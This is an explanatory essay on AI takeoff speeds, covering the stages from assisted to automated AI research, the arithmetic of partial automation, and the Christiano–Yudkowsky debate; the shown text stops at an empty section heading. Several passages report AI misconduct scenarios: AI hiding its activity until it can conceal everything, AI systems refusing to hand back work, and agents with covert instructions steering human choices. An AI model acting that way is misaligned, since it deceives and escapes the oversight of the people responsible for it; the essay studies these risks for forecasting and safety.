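# Slow AI takeoff: scenarios in which AI speeds up research for years before humans fall out of the loop

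## What a takeoff is and why it might come in stages

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Most authors say it begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, and ends with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good's mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those do the next round.

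People disagree about how abrupt a takeoff would be. In a fast takeoff, AI becomes overwhelmingly capable within months or less, before weaker AI has changed the world much. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI transforms research or the economy for years before superintelligence exists. Many forecasters who expect some version of a slow takeoff think it will happen in stages, which vary considerably in length and in how much work is left for people.

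### Three stages

A slow takeoff starts with assisted research, in which people run the laboratories and choose the projects, and AI makes them faster. In the typical scenario this lasts for years. Better AI already helps to build better AI during this period, but the feedback loop is weak while AI contributes to only part of the work. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives an example in which Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, so the company saves 0.05 percent of its time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, a gain too small to notice. Bostrom calls the end of this period "crossover", the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work.

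After crossover comes automated research, the stage in which AI systems do nearly all AI R&D (the research and engineering that produce better AI systems) and people are mostly out of the loop. Forecasters who expect this stage tend to think it would last months, largely because the AI workforce would be so large and grow so fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, considers AI that matches expert researchers at running costs like today's. One leading developer's chips could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Even at the present rate of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the population of American researchers took seven decades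 to grow that much.

Finally, the effects spread to other technology and the economy. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Experts disagree about how soon these effects would follow the automation of AI research. At a 2025 workshop described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), some participants found it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected each new field to require costly data collection and slow trial and error, which would leave a lag between automation inside AI companies and large effects outside them.

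AI research would be automated first because it happens on computers, and because the companies that want to automate it employ the people who know how it is done. Improving software also involves shorter delays than improving chips. The main delay in software is training a new leading model, which takes about three months according to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025). Getting better chip technology into production takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Forethought therefore expects the switch from human-driven to AI-driven progress to be most sudden in software, less sudden in chip technology and least sudden in chip production.

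The start and end of that switch are matters of convention. Forethought compares how much 1 percent more AI workers would speed up progress with how much 1 percent more human workers would. The transition begins when the AI speedup first exceeds a tenth of the human speedup, and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. By that measure, the transition could take anywhere from months to decades.

### What "fast" and "slow" measure

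People who argue about takeoff speed often mean different things by it. Some mean how long the takeoff lasts in calendar time, and others mean how smooth it is. They also differ on whether to measure AI's ability inside a laboratory or change in the world outside.

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. Most of what forecasters now call "slow" would be moderate on his scale.

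A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity, which is a jump far above the earlier trend. In the comments on *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader imagines that computing power alone is enough to reach superintelligence. Training the superintelligence takes 10³⁴ operations, and training the first AI that transforms the economy takes 3 × 10³³. Progress is smooth in this scenario, but the two systems might arrive only a year apart because the gap is little more than threefold. The post itself argues that smooth progress may well get to the end sooner than jumpy progress, since developers can use early AI to help build later AI. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model dates from 2023, put about 15 percent on a takeoff of under a year and about 60 percent on one of under five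 years, even without a discontinuity.

Whether takeoff is measured in the laboratory or in the outside world may matter most. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that this definition and Bostrom's can give different answers if rapid gains happen inside laboratories before deployment. A takeoff measured in the laboratory could then be over while economic statistics still looked ordinary.

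In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) prefers to measure takeoff by progress in the outside world, partly because "AGI" and "superintelligence" are hard to pin down. Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields like batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human rate, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, physical technology changes little for some months while the software improves, and then centuries of progress arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs automated chip-making and other physical work, so outsiders see signs of it earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable "within a matter of years". Cotra suspects that most people who don't worry about AI expect no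 takeoff at all.

This helps to explain how "slow" went from meaning centuries, as Bostrom used it, to meaning a few years. An early definition by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord already called a takeoff of months "fast" and one of years "slow". Christiano then used "slow" for a takeoff in which the economy grows faster than any in history, which is slow only compared with a takeoff of days or weeks. People have never agreed on what the word means. Another LessWrong commenter complained that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and preferred to name a start, an end and a number of years.

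### In the loop and out of it

People can do AI research themselves, or they can direct it, choosing the questions and experiments while AI does the work. They can also review it, checking what AI has done before anyone relies on it, or have no part in it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides what companies delegate to AI into execution, review and decision-making. Decision-making covers setting the direction of research and authorising consequential steps, such as a costly training run or the release of a model. According to the paper, leading companies have nearly finished delegating execution and are quickly delegating review, while people still make most of the large decisions. So people may keep directing research after they have stopped checking most of it. At Anthropic, for instance, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000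 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50.

A single autonomy rating for a whole laboratory would hide differences between tasks. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of a mathematics and search model rated the autonomy of AI in their own workflow on a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying models reached level 4, where AI plans and iterates within objectives that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at level 2, where AI follows procedures that people have specified. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places most current systems across science at or below the level where AI executes the work and people verify it.

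People can also be present without being in control. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Someone who approves whatever arrives does neither. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. "Out of the loop" therefore means that research goes on without people doing, directing or meaningfully checking most of it. A company could reach that state even if people still formally approved every step.

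### The arithmetic of partial automation

Why should progress change so much when the last people leave, if AI was already doing most of the work? The usual answer comes from Amdahl's law, a formula that computer engineers use for machines with many processors. If AI does a share *p* of the work, and does it *N* times faster than people, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI-assisted work, treating human thinking as the part that adding more AI agents cannot speed up. For example, a project might take people 100 weeks, and AI might work 100 times faster than they would.

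| Share done by AI | People's part | AI's part | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 weeks | 0.5 weeks | 50.5 weeks | about 2 times |
| 90% | 10 weeks | 0.9 weeks | 10.9 weeks | about 9 times |
| 99% | 1 week | 0.99 weeks | 1.99 weeks | about 50 times |
| 100% | none | 1 week | 1 week | 100 times |

If a share *p* of the work is automated, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). Automating half the work can therefore at most double the speed, however fast the AI is, while going from 98 to 99 percent raises the limit from 50 times to 100. The AI's speed matters much more near full automation. If AI works 1,000 times faster than people, 99 percent automation gives a speed-up of about 91 and full automation gives 1,000. Steady progress through the list of tasks would thus produce modest speed-ups for years and then a very abrupt increase, which is the main reason to expect a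 long assisted stage and a short automated one.

The same arithmetic puts pressure on companies to automate more of the work. Pistillo and colleagues note that each further step of automation yields more than the last, so companies give up more and more by keeping people involved. Anthropic has reported that sessions with Claude, its AI model, spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input.

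All this assumes that the tasks must happen in sequence, that nobody can skip one, and that the list of tasks stays the same. None of these holds exactly. Researchers can lean on what has become cheap, say by running many more experiments in place of thinking hard about which one to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a more general ceiling, for the case of unlimited AI labour:

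*L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Here *L* is the human workforce, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is how easily one kind of task can replace another. If σ is zero, tasks can't replace each other at all, and automating 90 percent of them gives a speed-up of at most 10, which is Amdahl's ceiling. If σ is one half, the ceiling at 90 percent is 100. Nobody has good data on which value is right for AI research. But for any σ below one, the ceiling stays finite until α reaches 100 percent, so the remaining human tasks still limit the pace.

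The list of tasks might also grow. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs a new contribution that AI cannot yet make. Full automation would then keep receding, even if research moved very quickly.

Some delays have nothing to do with people. A three-month training run takes just as long if an AI starts it, and experiments compete for a limited stock of chips. Careful authors therefore separate labour uplift, which is how many times more productive AI makes researchers, from the pace of progress, which rises by less. The 100 in the bottom row of the table is best read as an upper limit. Forethought reports estimates of 2 to 20 times for the initial speed-up from automating software research, and calls them very speculative.

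### Why the length of each stage matters

The period of assisted research gives governments and the public warning and a chance to prepare, provided they can see AI changing how research is done. They may not be able to see it. Toner and colleagues take seriously the possibility that research could accelerate enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside. Laws and institutions already take years to respond to a new technology, and they may not speed up just because AI research has.

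Time to test safety methods is scarce during automated research. A technique that works on one generation of AI needs testing on the next. If several generations pass within months, a hidden flaw in one system can reach its successors before anyone finds it. By then, fewer people would understand the research well enough to look for such flaws.

How quickly a takeoff spreads to other technology affects who holds power. Cotra argues that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on the rest. If it becomes a lead of a year or two, rivals have time to catch up. Defences may also lag behind attacks for physical reasons. For example, Chan, Winter and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give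 it to each person.

A longer takeoff is generally better on all these counts, though perhaps by less than it seems. A forum essay, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, favors slow takeoff but doubts that it is unambiguously safer, because weaker AI would already have disrupted the economy and much of society, so that "everything is already really weird before there's any real danger".

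## Christiano's 2018 case for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which became the standard case for a slow takeoff. Many people in his field expected a fast one, in which a small group would build the first AGI and overtake everyone else. Christiano argued that weaker AI would transform the world first. He thought the two sides disagreed much more about what would happen before superintelligence than after it.

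### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

In full, Christiano's definition requires a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles, before the first one-year interval in which it does. The same goes for eight years and two. Output that doubles in *T* years grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

| Time for output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly today's pace) | 3% |
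| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A "slow" takeoff therefore includes a period in which the world economy grows about six times as fast as it does now.

The word "complete" means that the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. If the two could overlap, nearly any explosive growth would count as slow, because an economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending at the same moment. If growth accelerates smoothly, with each doubling taking a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, the takeoff counts as slow as long as that fraction is at least a quarter. Doublings of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years easily meet that condition, but a jump from today's pace straight to a one-year doubling would not count as slow. Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff was more extreme, with growth going from 3 percent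 a year to 3,000 percent without a period at 30 percent in between. Output growing at 3,000 percent a year doubles about every ten weeks.

Christiano also claimed that AI matters sooner if takeoff is slow. If superintelligence arrives on a given date, a slow takeoff means that AI has already been remaking the economy for several years by then, while a fast takeoff means that those years look much like the present. This claim depends on holding the date fixed. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to be further in the future.

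A lead in AI would also matter less in a slow takeoff. Whoever builds AGI first in a fast takeoff gets a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to impose its will on everyone else, but in a slow takeoff its rivals already have AI that is nearly as good. Christiano allowed that a 12-month lead might still be decisive, but thought that getting one would be about as hard as developing aeroplanes 30 years before anyone else. The table shows roughly why. Once output doubles every year, one year contains as much growth as 23 years do now, and few developers have ever been that far ahead of their competitors.

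### The basic argument

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that, for most things people try to build, a slightly worse version is easier to work out than the full version. If many groups are trying, and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will get it working before anybody finishes the full version. So before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly less intelligent one.

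Christiano's second premise is that this weaker AI would still transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better system would. If both premises are true, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that earlier AI has already transformed.

Christiano also argued from financial incentives. If a company could raise some sum to train an AGI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to collect six months of enormous profits. A fast takeoff requires that nobody took that opportunity, or that it never existed because the cheaper AI wasn't much use.

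The argument is weakest on that last possibility, because a precursor can share nearly all of a successful design and still achieve very little. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short post that went with the essay, Christiano said that the basic argument had a great historical track record, and named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. A fission chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, so a bomb with too little uranium fails instead of producing a slightly smaller explosion. But in that case there were strong reasons to expect a jump. Christiano wrote that he would be "pretty persuaded" by arguments for fast takeoff that were anywhere near as strong, but that he hadn't yet found any argument for fast takeoff convincing.

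### Chimpanzees and humans

The argument he took most seriously comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago and still have similar brains, but only humans do science. If AI develops in the same way, the last system before AGI will be like a chimpanzee, nearly useless as a researcher, and the next one will be like a human.

Christiano replied that evolution selects for the success of individuals rather than for scientific ability. An individual gains little from passing knowledge on to the next generation, however much the group gains. Evolution also doesn't select for skills that will matter only to distant descendants. There could therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees far better at designing technology but that had little selection pressure behind them. AI developers work on usefulness directly, so he expected it to improve more steadily.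 He added that a chimpanzee-equivalent AI built to be useful would look nothing like a chimpanzee, and would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in 2018.

Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, named this the "changing selection pressures" argument and set out to criticise it. A participant in the discussion of that piece thought that part of the argument supports a fast takeoff instead, because if simple changes can make a chimpanzee much better at accumulating culture, they might do something similar for a neural network. Christiano would have to answer that developers, who are looking for such changes, will find them while their systems are still weak in other ways. The human case shows that small changes can produce large gains in brains, but not when a deliberate search would find those changes. Ngo moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, and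 remarked that even Christiano's version was much faster than any mainstream view.

Readers of the essay also raised a harder case, the mathematician John von Neumann, who was vastly better at technical work than other people even though his brain was about the same size. Christiano accepted that his reply was somewhat weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

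In *Paul Christiano* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a chimpanzee growing steadily smarter would be worth nothing until it was worth nearly as much as a person. Christiano asked him to imagine "intensely domesticated chimps" trying to be good employees, which he thought would be quite valuable well before they reached human intelligence. But he also said he wouldn't be surprised if the gap between chimpanzees and humans was smaller than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two successive OpenAI models. For that reason, he expected very useful AI to arrive fairly abruptly. This is a problem for the 2018 argument, because even if the slightly worse version may be possible to build, developers could skip it if each new model is a bigger step than the one from chimpanzee to human.

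### Missing insights and other arguments for a jump

Another argument for a fast takeoff is that intelligence has a "secret sauce", a key insight without which AI stays weak. Christiano replied in 2018 that technology seldom works that way and that he saw no reason for AGI to be an exception. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he added that when many people have worked hard on a problem, they have rarely overlooked one simple thing that makes a huge difference. A clever algorithm worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing power would be a "really exceptional find", and such finds get rarer as a field matures. He thought a single idea was more likely to bring a tenfold improvement in machine learning than in aircraft design. He expected progress to become more and more boring, but said he would have more sympathy for the fast view if progress kept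 coming in big wins from small groups.

A related idea is that AI becomes universal at some threshold, after which it can learn anything given enough time. Crossing the threshold would matter most if AI were already very capable in other respects and lacked only universality. Christiano pointed out that designers who valued universality would accept higher costs or lower speed to get it early. AI would then cross the threshold while it was still too slow or too weak in other respects to transform anything.

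He answered most of the remaining arguments with some form of his basic argument. Powerful AI might be very quick to deploy, but AI of middling ability would take longer. Huge numbers of copies of a model can run as soon as its training ends, which could look like a jump, but somebody would already have trained a worse model. AI that is great at improving itself will come after AI that is mediocre at it. He replied to the suggestion that AGI might appear as a side effect of other work by saying that people would see it coming and invest heavily. He said he didn't yet understand the argument that understanding tends to "click" all at once.

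These replies establish the order of events but not the time between them. Mediocre self-improvement could precede great self-improvement by five years or by five days, a point Yudkowsky pressed hard when he debated Christiano in 2021. Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which Scott Alexander wrote after the debate.

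### How long the stages last

In the 2021 interview, Christiano said the first stage would begin when AI had roughly doubled what people get done. He was very unsure when that would happen, and gave it a 5 to 10 percent chance within 10 years, about 25 percent within 20 and about 50 percent within 40. He was more confident about the next step. He thought it would take perhaps three years, with a best guess of one to five, to go from doubled human productivity to AI that makes human labour essentially obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of this taking only a month.

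Christiano based his estimate of "years rather than decades" on how fast AI was getting cheaper. The cost of doing a given task with AI was halving about every year. This has little effect on total output while AI does little of the world's work, as with cheaper neural networks for self-driving cars. Once AI can replace researchers and other workers, halving its cost lets people run twice as many copies for the same money, which is more like having twice as many workers. He thought other bottlenecks would absorb some of the gain, but not most of it.

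Christiano illustrated this with a deliberately unrealistic model in which people and AI are interchangeable and total output is the sum of what each produces. Suppose, for example, that AI starts at 1 percent of human output and doubles every year, while human output grows by 3 percent a year. Total output then grows by 4 percent in the first year, 24 percent in the sixth and 52 percent in the eighth. It slightly more than doubles over years four to seven, before it has doubled in any single year, so a fairly sharp bend in the curve can still count as a slow takeoff. AI's doubling time is fixed in this example, but if AI's output also goes into improving AI, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

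Christiano thought such a loop had precedents. World output once took 10,000 years or more to double, and by the twentieth century it took about 20 years. For most of that time, more output meant more food, more people and so more ideas. The loop weakened when people stopped having as many children as they could feed. AI could restore it, because a richer world can build more AI workers.

Automated research arrives at some point during the three years. Christiano imagined that AI was doubling in productivity every year through human effort alone, and then reached parity with the human researchers. That is like adding a second research team of the same size. The next doubling might then take six months, or closer to a year if improvements were getting harder to find, but it wouldn't take a week. AI would already be doing impressive things elsewhere in the year or two before parity, since a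 system that matches people at AI research would match them at much else. He pictured this happening in something like a $500 billion project at Google, which would be busy automating Google and the firms around it while governments and everyone else watched. He agreed with the fast view that such a company might well put most of its AI to work on improving AI, but he disputed that the company could be small or obscure when it did so.

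In this account, people lose control of events more gradually, and Christiano didn't say how long that would take. He described a possible world with 10 billion people and 100 billion human-level AI systems, in which people check on AI only by asking other AI. If those systems don't want what people want, then "humans will have less and less idea what's going on". He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever quite happens, and can't work out whom to hold responsible. Taking the work back would be hard, partly because nobody else could do it as well and partly because the AI systems might refuse to give it up. Even when things go well, he expected AI to be doing almost all of the safety research before the end.

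By 2023 his dates had moved closer. He told Patel there was a 15 percent chance by 2030, and a 40 percent chance by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a large part of a star's energy. He had chosen these figures some months before the interview and called them "pretty made up". To meet the earlier date, AI would need to be doing human jobs within three or four years. That would leave a couple of years to reach a civilisation using around a billion times the energy of the sunlight that falls on Earth. He expected the gap to be only weeks or months if counted from when AI could do literally all human cognitive work, but AI would command high wages compared with people well before then. In 2026 he published a scenario of superintelligence within a year.

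He also argued that the work of deploying AI might prolong the assisted stage. He thought there was about a 50% chance that a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute would still need a lot of work before companies could use it in most jobs, including collecting data for each role and reorganizing how the work was done. Such delays make it more likely that weaker AI spreads through the economy before stronger AI exists, but they also mean that a system can be very capable for some time before its effects appear in the economy.

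### Is output the right thing to measure?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo bases an objection on that delay. He thinks world output is a poor guide to what people should care about, which is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change how things turn out. Some AI abilities raise output after a lag, and some, perhaps different ones, bring about the point of no return after a lag of their own. Anyone who expects higher output and the point of no return to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the lags are similar, and Kokotajlo sees no reason to assume either. The abilities that raise output might not exist yet when the decisive events happen, or they might not have spread far enough to show up in the figures. Yudkowsky holds an extreme version of this view, and expects output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends.

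The definition uses world output as a proxy for how much the world has already changed. Christiano claimed in 2018 that AGI would arrive in a world where "everything is already going crazy", and a four-year doubling of output is a way to check whether that has happened. If output has doubled in four years, then companies, armies and governments are already using powerful AI, and whoever builds the next system has to contend with them. If an AI takes over while growth is still at 3 percent, the definition counts the slow-takeoff forecast as having failed, which seems right.

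The definition works less well if an AI company has automated its research, or an army its planning, while regulation and slow adoption hold back everything else. The growth figures would then not reflect the changes that decide who holds power. The four-year doubling might also arrive on schedule, but with the point of no return partway through it.

In 2023, Christiano told Patel that extrapolating the economic value of AI was "not great" as a way to forecast progress, though he wasn't sure that judging how smart each model seemed was any better. He thought forecasting would get easier once AI was doing real jobs and there was a trend to extend. But he expected that by the time anyone had a clear trend, the end of the process would be only a year or two away.

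## Yudkowsky's fast takeoff and the 2021 debate

I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion contains the oldest argument for a fast takeoff. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work can also design a better machine than they can. This argument doesn't determine how long each round of improvement takes, and most of the later debate has been about that.

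Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, thinks the rounds would be very short. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, through many inventions over decades or centuries, each making the next ones easier. Yudkowsky expected the change to take a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning.

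Christiano took over the gradualist side with his 2018 essay. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through that essay passage by passage in an online chat, and the two then argued on and off for a week, with Ajeya Cotra joining later.

### Why weak AI might change little

Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come before the decisive one, but doubted that they would matter much. He thought Christiano kept assuming that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have at least 10 percent of the impact. He knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and 10 percent of its transactions.

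Part of his case is that regulation and slow adoption keep weak AI from raising output. By 2021 scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait was for permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would gain almost nothing. He made the same point about housing, which planning laws often block, and about self-driving cars, which he thought regulators might not approve until some years after the world had ended. In his view, small improvements in intelligence have little economic effect because only an invention clever enough to get around these institutions gets adopted.

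Christiano and Cotra replied that houses and medicine were the wrong places to look. They expected AI to go first into chips, data centres, factories and shipping, where regulators interfere less and the gains help produce more AI. Yudkowsky agreed that this would matter if the whole chip manufacturing cycle opened up to AI. He still expected little effect on total output, since chip production could quadruple and add only a few percent to it.

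He also thought general ability might arrive at a threshold. A self-driving car that copes with 99 percent of road situations is almost worthless, and he thought GPT-3 had few uses for a similar reason. Concealment might have a threshold too. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of its activity would expect to get caught, so it would do nothing until it was sure of hiding everything. A small gain in ability would then change its behaviour greatly, and outside observers would have seen nothing odd beforehand.

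Past the threshold, he expected AI to improve at everything at once. Humans never evolved separate abilities for chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. The same brain that was good for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be good for all three. An AI that improved the equivalent part of its own design would get better at everything that depends on it. It could also do things that people can't, such as making its brain 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips.

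### From mediocre to great self-improvement

Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Over 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows to about 22,000 times its original size. If self-improvement works like this, the mediocre system might come only a month, or even an hour, before the great one.

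This analogy supports the existence of a threshold better than it supports rapid growth beyond it. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction needs about 700 generations to double, which is quick in a reactor only because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each generation of AI took months to design and train, slightly exceeding the threshold would make little visible difference at first. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, also doubted that AI has any equivalent of wasted neutrons. If it has none, any AI that can keep improving itself would already be past the threshold, however slowly it improved.

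Yudkowsky thinks faster minds would shorten the time between generations of computer chips. In a 2013 paper he imagined minds that run a million times faster than human ones, and so do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He asked whether they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation. Presumably they wouldn't, but Astral Codex Ten points out that at such speeds something other than thinking would limit progress.

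Cotra suggested a way to state the disagreement, and Christiano agreed that it was probably the main one. It concerned how long an AI, left to itself, would take to reach superintelligence. Christiano thought this time would be finite but enormous for early systems and would then fall steadily, perhaps halving every year. Yudkowsky thought it would be infinite until AI crossed a threshold and fairly short right after. Both agreed that AI able to do it in two years would come before AI able to do it in two hours. They disagreed about whether it would come more than two years before. If it didn't, the faster system would arrive while the slower one was still working.

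Progress also gets very fast at the end of Christiano's scenario, in which the doubling time falls from a year to six months once AI takes over the research. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the takeover would fit into one year.

### What human evolution shows

Christiano's essay explained the gap between chimpanzees and humans by saying that evolution wasn't selecting for science. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it changed fairly few genes and turned an animal that was good at what chimpanzees do into one that could eventually build a nuclear plant. So some designs gain many abilities at once from a small change, and AI developers might find one before weaker AI has spread through the economy.

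In the debate, Christiano argued instead that humans are mostly chimpanzees with bigger brains. Chimpanzees are already extremely clever by animal standards, and brains had been growing faster and faster among both primates and birds. He estimated that the difference in brain size would put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the average human, equivalent to an IQ of 40. On that view, humans became more intelligent through steady growth in brain size, and AI companies had likewise been improving their models by making them steadily bigger.

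Yudkowsky called the comparison blatantly false, because people with IQs that low have often suffered brain damage. He also asked why human-level intelligence hadn't evolved first in elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, or in the larger dinosaurs. Christiano replied that elephants need big brains to run big bodies, and Cotra said they have fewer connections between neurons. She thought evolution might not have rewarded intelligence very much.

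Cotra then noticed that Yudkowsky had argued for better brain "algorithms" arising somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, not specifically between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky granted that his view didn't require a breakthrough in that later period, though he still expected a good deal had changed. This seems to me the weakest point in his argument from evolution, because a fast takeoff requires the jump to come late.

 

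However, even a smooth trend may be too fast for the economy to keep up with. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged with the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. Applying that ratio to the history of AI research since 1955 gives about a year for the step from chimpanzee to human. Alexander didn't offer this as a forecast, but a year is far too short for chimpanzee-level AI to double world output.

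### Whether past technologies jumped

Yudkowsky thought the Wright brothers and the atomic bomb were typical of how important technology arrives. The Wrights built prototypes before their Flyer, but those weren't slightly slower aeroplanes. Christiano replied that the Flyer wasn't much use, and that by the time aeroplanes mattered, an industry was improving them. He accepted that the bomb was a real jump, but thought a jump of that size was the most extreme that was plausible for AI.

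The research group AI Impacts had already tried to find out how common such jumps are. It collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped (AI Impacts, 2019). Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) reports the results for 38 trends in 21 areas. The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. A new machine that reaches 800 delivers 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years early. The researchers counted any jump of more than ten years, called it large if it exceeded a hundred, and called it robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

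| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events account for the 14 jumps in the last column. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had such jumps, but the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so the share for technology in general is probably much lower. One of the investigators agreed, in a comment on the LessWrong post *A prior for technological discontinuities*, that their work gave no evidence of how common jumps are overall.

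The atomic bomb was the clearest case. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no clear jump in destruction per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. Grace (2020), by the project's lead author, lists four things that might explain the jump: the bomb used a newly discovered physical phenomenon, it needed a critical mass, spending rose enormously, and people learned that it was possible only when it was already worth a huge effort. The last two fit AI badly, since companies have known for years that AGI would be valuable and already spend heavily on it. Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about whether AI has anything like a critical mass.

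The history of aeroplanes gives some support to both sides. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump, in 1956, worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. But the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, which put it more than a century ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. Grace explains that aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster but couldn't fly far enough to cross the ocean, so when they could, years of improvement showed up in a single crossing. Yudkowsky expects something similar from AI, with smooth underlying progress and a jump in the results people care about.

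On balance, the study supports Christiano. Of the 39 large jumps, 32 were in features such as the size of ships or the height of buildings. None were in the six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product did its job, though six is a small sample. The study also found no jump of more than ten years' progress in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, or from AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012.

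Go fit Christiano's view of smooth progress less well. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, after forecasters with good records had given it about a 20 percent chance. Christiano first estimated that its successor AlphaZero was about five years ahead of the trend, then raised this to about ten. He explained the gap by saying that hardly anyone had worked on Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. Yudkowsky suspected that people can always find a measure afterwards that makes progress look smooth.

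### Whether investors smooth progress

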